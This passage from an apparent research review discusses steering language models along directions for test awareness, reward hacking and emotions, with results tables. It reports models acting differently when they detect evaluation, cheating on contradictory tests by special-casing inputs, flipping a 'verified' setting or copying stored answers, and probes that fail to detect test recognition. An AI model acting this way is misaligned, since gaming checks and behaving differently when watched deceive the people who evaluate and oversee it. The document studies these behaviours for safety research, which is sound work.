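| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
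| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Steering moved the rate in the expected direction on nearly every set of prompts. Adding the direction and subtracting it had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, although steering with a random direction of equal length would be a useful further check.

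The written statement "this is not an evaluation" had a far larger effect than steering. This may be partly because the model had learned an explicit rule about evaluations, and the statement makes it clear that the rule doesn't apply. Telling the model that it was deployed had much less effect, leaving the rate on MMLU at 98.3 percent. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time.

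Steering towards deployment had roughly as strong an effect on MMLU as on WildChat, lowering the log-odds by about 3.5 on MMLU and 3.0 on WildChat. The rate on MMLU fell by only 9 percentage points because the multiple-choice format was a much stronger cue. On BBH the log-odds fell by only 1.0, so the strength of the effect varies between tasks.

### A direction that steers but does not predict

The direction that worked best for steering was a poor predictor of when the model would print the sign. Donnelly and colleagues tested it just before the model started reasoning and found an AUROC no better than chance on WildChat (0.48) and on two sets of prompts designed to study test recognition (0.44 and 0.49). The AUROC was 0.93 on BBH, but the prompt's first word alone predicts the sign there with an AUROC of 0.97.

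If the model's position along this direction normally determined whether it printed the sign, that position should have predicted the sign. The model may recognise tests in another way, with steering producing the same output through a process it doesn't usually use. Or it may recognise the test only later, while reasoning. The steering results alone therefore don't show that the direction is the model's own representation of being tested.

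Other methods did somewhat better. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across the four sets of prompts, and a method that translates hidden states into likely words had 0.72. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Montoya and colleagues are more optimistic, because their probes reached 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5 on coding tasks, even though they trained the probes only on other kinds of text. Donnelly and colleagues had the harder task, because they used only hidden states from before the sign appeared, while Montoya and colleagues used hidden states from the response itself.

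### What a deliberately trained model can show

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. It is useful here because each answer shows whether the model treated the prompt as a test. With an ordinary model, researchers usually know only whether a prompt came from a benchmark, and the model can mistake a benchmark question for a normal request.

Researchers can use a model organism to show that a steering method works on a behaviour that depends on recognising tests, but not to measure how much an ordinary model's behaviour depends on recognising them, because they created the dependence themselves. The studies of ordinary models that Donnelly and colleagues review reached different results. In some, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of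 open-weight models.

The trained signal may also cover only part of the concept. The original Qwen3.5-27B sometimes writes that a prompt looks like an exam question, and sometimes that someone seems to be testing its intentions. The section sign tended to appear on the same prompts as the first kind of remark (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not the second (−0.09). When the model worked as an agent using tools, the sign was rare even with a system prompt stating that the model was being tested, at 6.3 percent on one benchmark and 0.4 percent on another. Much coding work is now done by agents using tools, so the results may not apply to it.

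*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the same distinction matters in Qwen3-32B, which had no special training. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its boundaries. The gap appeared under every steering condition. Suppressing "being tested" as a single concept could therefore change behaviour in different ways, depending on which kind of recognition it removes.

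*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a dataset of code-writing tasks. Directions related to sycophancy, the tendency to please people, raised measured test awareness about as much as directions related to scheming. The study excluded results where more than 10 percent of the code was invalid.

Whether a program or a person grades the answer seems to matter too. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* computed a direction in Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts, one saying that a program would grade the answer and the other that a human would. Both prompts describe an assessment, so the direction shouldn't represent being tested in general. Steering towards automated grading increased reward hacking and other bad behaviour, and steering towards a human grader reduced it. The researchers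 say they don't know how to interpret this. One possible explanation is that the model has learned that cheating is more likely to succeed against a program than against a person.

### Gaming tests that no honest program can pass

Reward hacking is easy to count when the tests contradict the task. If a test for `finalPrice` requires a price of 10 with a discount of 3 to give 8 instead of 7, a model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing a special case for those inputs. A model that doesn't cheat submits a correct program, which fails the test.

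Such tests are well suited to studying concepts about the model's situation, because the rate of cheating depends heavily on what the model is told. In *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 83 of 100 attempts at easy problems with contradictory tests when told to pass "by any means necessary". An instruction not to cheat lowers the rate, but by different amounts in different models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a drop from 37.5 to 20.0 percent in Claude Mythos Preview but only from 45.0 to 37.5 percent in Opus 4.6.

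Meek and colleagues compared instructions with steering on the same faulty tests. A written list of principles against reward hacking cut Qwen3.5-27B's hacking rate from 27 to 2 percent, about the same as their capped steering. They expect instructions to become less effective in long sessions, when the full text may no longer be in the model's context, but this experiment doesn't test that.

They tried to separate cheating from the moment of decision. Sentences in which the model decides to cheat and sentences in which it declines both tend to come just before it acts. They computed a direction for each type of sentence against the rest of the model's reasoning, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share, so the resulting direction shouldn't merely represent "about to act".

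The direction also has effects outside tests and code. When Meek and colleagues used it while the model wrote short stories, steering towards cheating made the main characters lie more often, and steering away made them somewhat more honest. The direction may therefore represent something broader, such as deception.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect of the written principles without the text. They computed a direction from sentences in which the model cites the principles, then raised the hidden states along that direction in runs whose prompts omitted the principles. This is the "concept on, text absent" cell of the two-by-two design. This steering reduced cheating but generally worked less well than capping the cheating direction. The most effective method was a vector trained to make honest decisions more likely. It eliminated cheating in the test runs, and the model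 solved 82 percent of the original tasks, compared with 75 percent without steering. With 60 runs per condition, that gain is four tasks and could easily be chance.

### Calm, desperation and cheating

People under pressure sometimes cut corners, and a model's representation of desperation could similarly make it more likely to cheat. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for emotion concepts such as calm and desperation, and showed that steering along them changes what a model writes. Anthropic builds its emotion probes from hidden states recorded on synthetic stories, according to *Section 5*, a summary of its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In that assessment, Anthropic used emotion vectors to study episodes in which apparent distress led to reward hacking.

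*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent follow-up on the small model Gemma-2-2B, reports results for steering on coding tests. It is weak evidence, because a forum rejected it under a rule against text written by language models, and the two models that judged the outputs often disagreed about what counted as cheating. But its results show why testing a single scenario isn't enough.

The author computed directions for calm and confidence from pairs of stories that differ in the main character's emotional state. In each scenario, the model has failed an impossible coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting that marks the solution as verified, or by copying an answer from a stored file. These are the cheating rates, each from 50 runs:

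| Way to cheat | Away from calm and confidence | No steering | Towards calm and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |

In the first scenario, calm and confidence seem to encourage cheating, the opposite of what the desperation explanation would predict. The drop to 4 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 in Fisher's exact test), but the rise to 44 percent could be (p = 0.09). In the second scenario, steering in either direction nearly eliminates cheating, perhaps because any disturbance makes the model less likely to find or use the stored answer. A researcher who had tested only one scenario could have concluded that calm makes models cheat or that it makes them honest, depending on the scenario.

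Opposite emotions also had similar effects in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), which steered a model as it solved hacking challenges. These challenges test ability, since the model is supposed to break in. Over ten runs, steering towards "calm" raised the score by 2.1 percentage points and steering towards "desperate" raised it by 2.0, although the two directions are partly opposed (cosine −0.41). The direction for "patient" is much closer to "calm" (cosine 0.86), but steering towards it raised the score by only 0.4 points. Steering towards "desperate" in ten more runs raised the score by 1.6 points, so its effect seems fairly stable. But it is hard to predict from an emotion's name how steering will affect the model's performance.

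### What emotion concepts imply about feelings

Even a clear effect of desperation on cheating wouldn't show that a model feels desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that a model can represent fear as a fictional character's or the user's. Human writing is full of emotions, so a model that learns to predict it will represent how frightened or desperate people tend to act. Steering can change the model's output by acting on that knowledge.

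The paper argues that evidence that an emotion is the model's own would have to track the model's history and circumstances in a way that emotion concepts learned from human text don't fully explain. Directions computed from stories about other people don't meet that standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is similarly cautious. It reports measurements of emotion concepts but says that Anthropic remains "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally.
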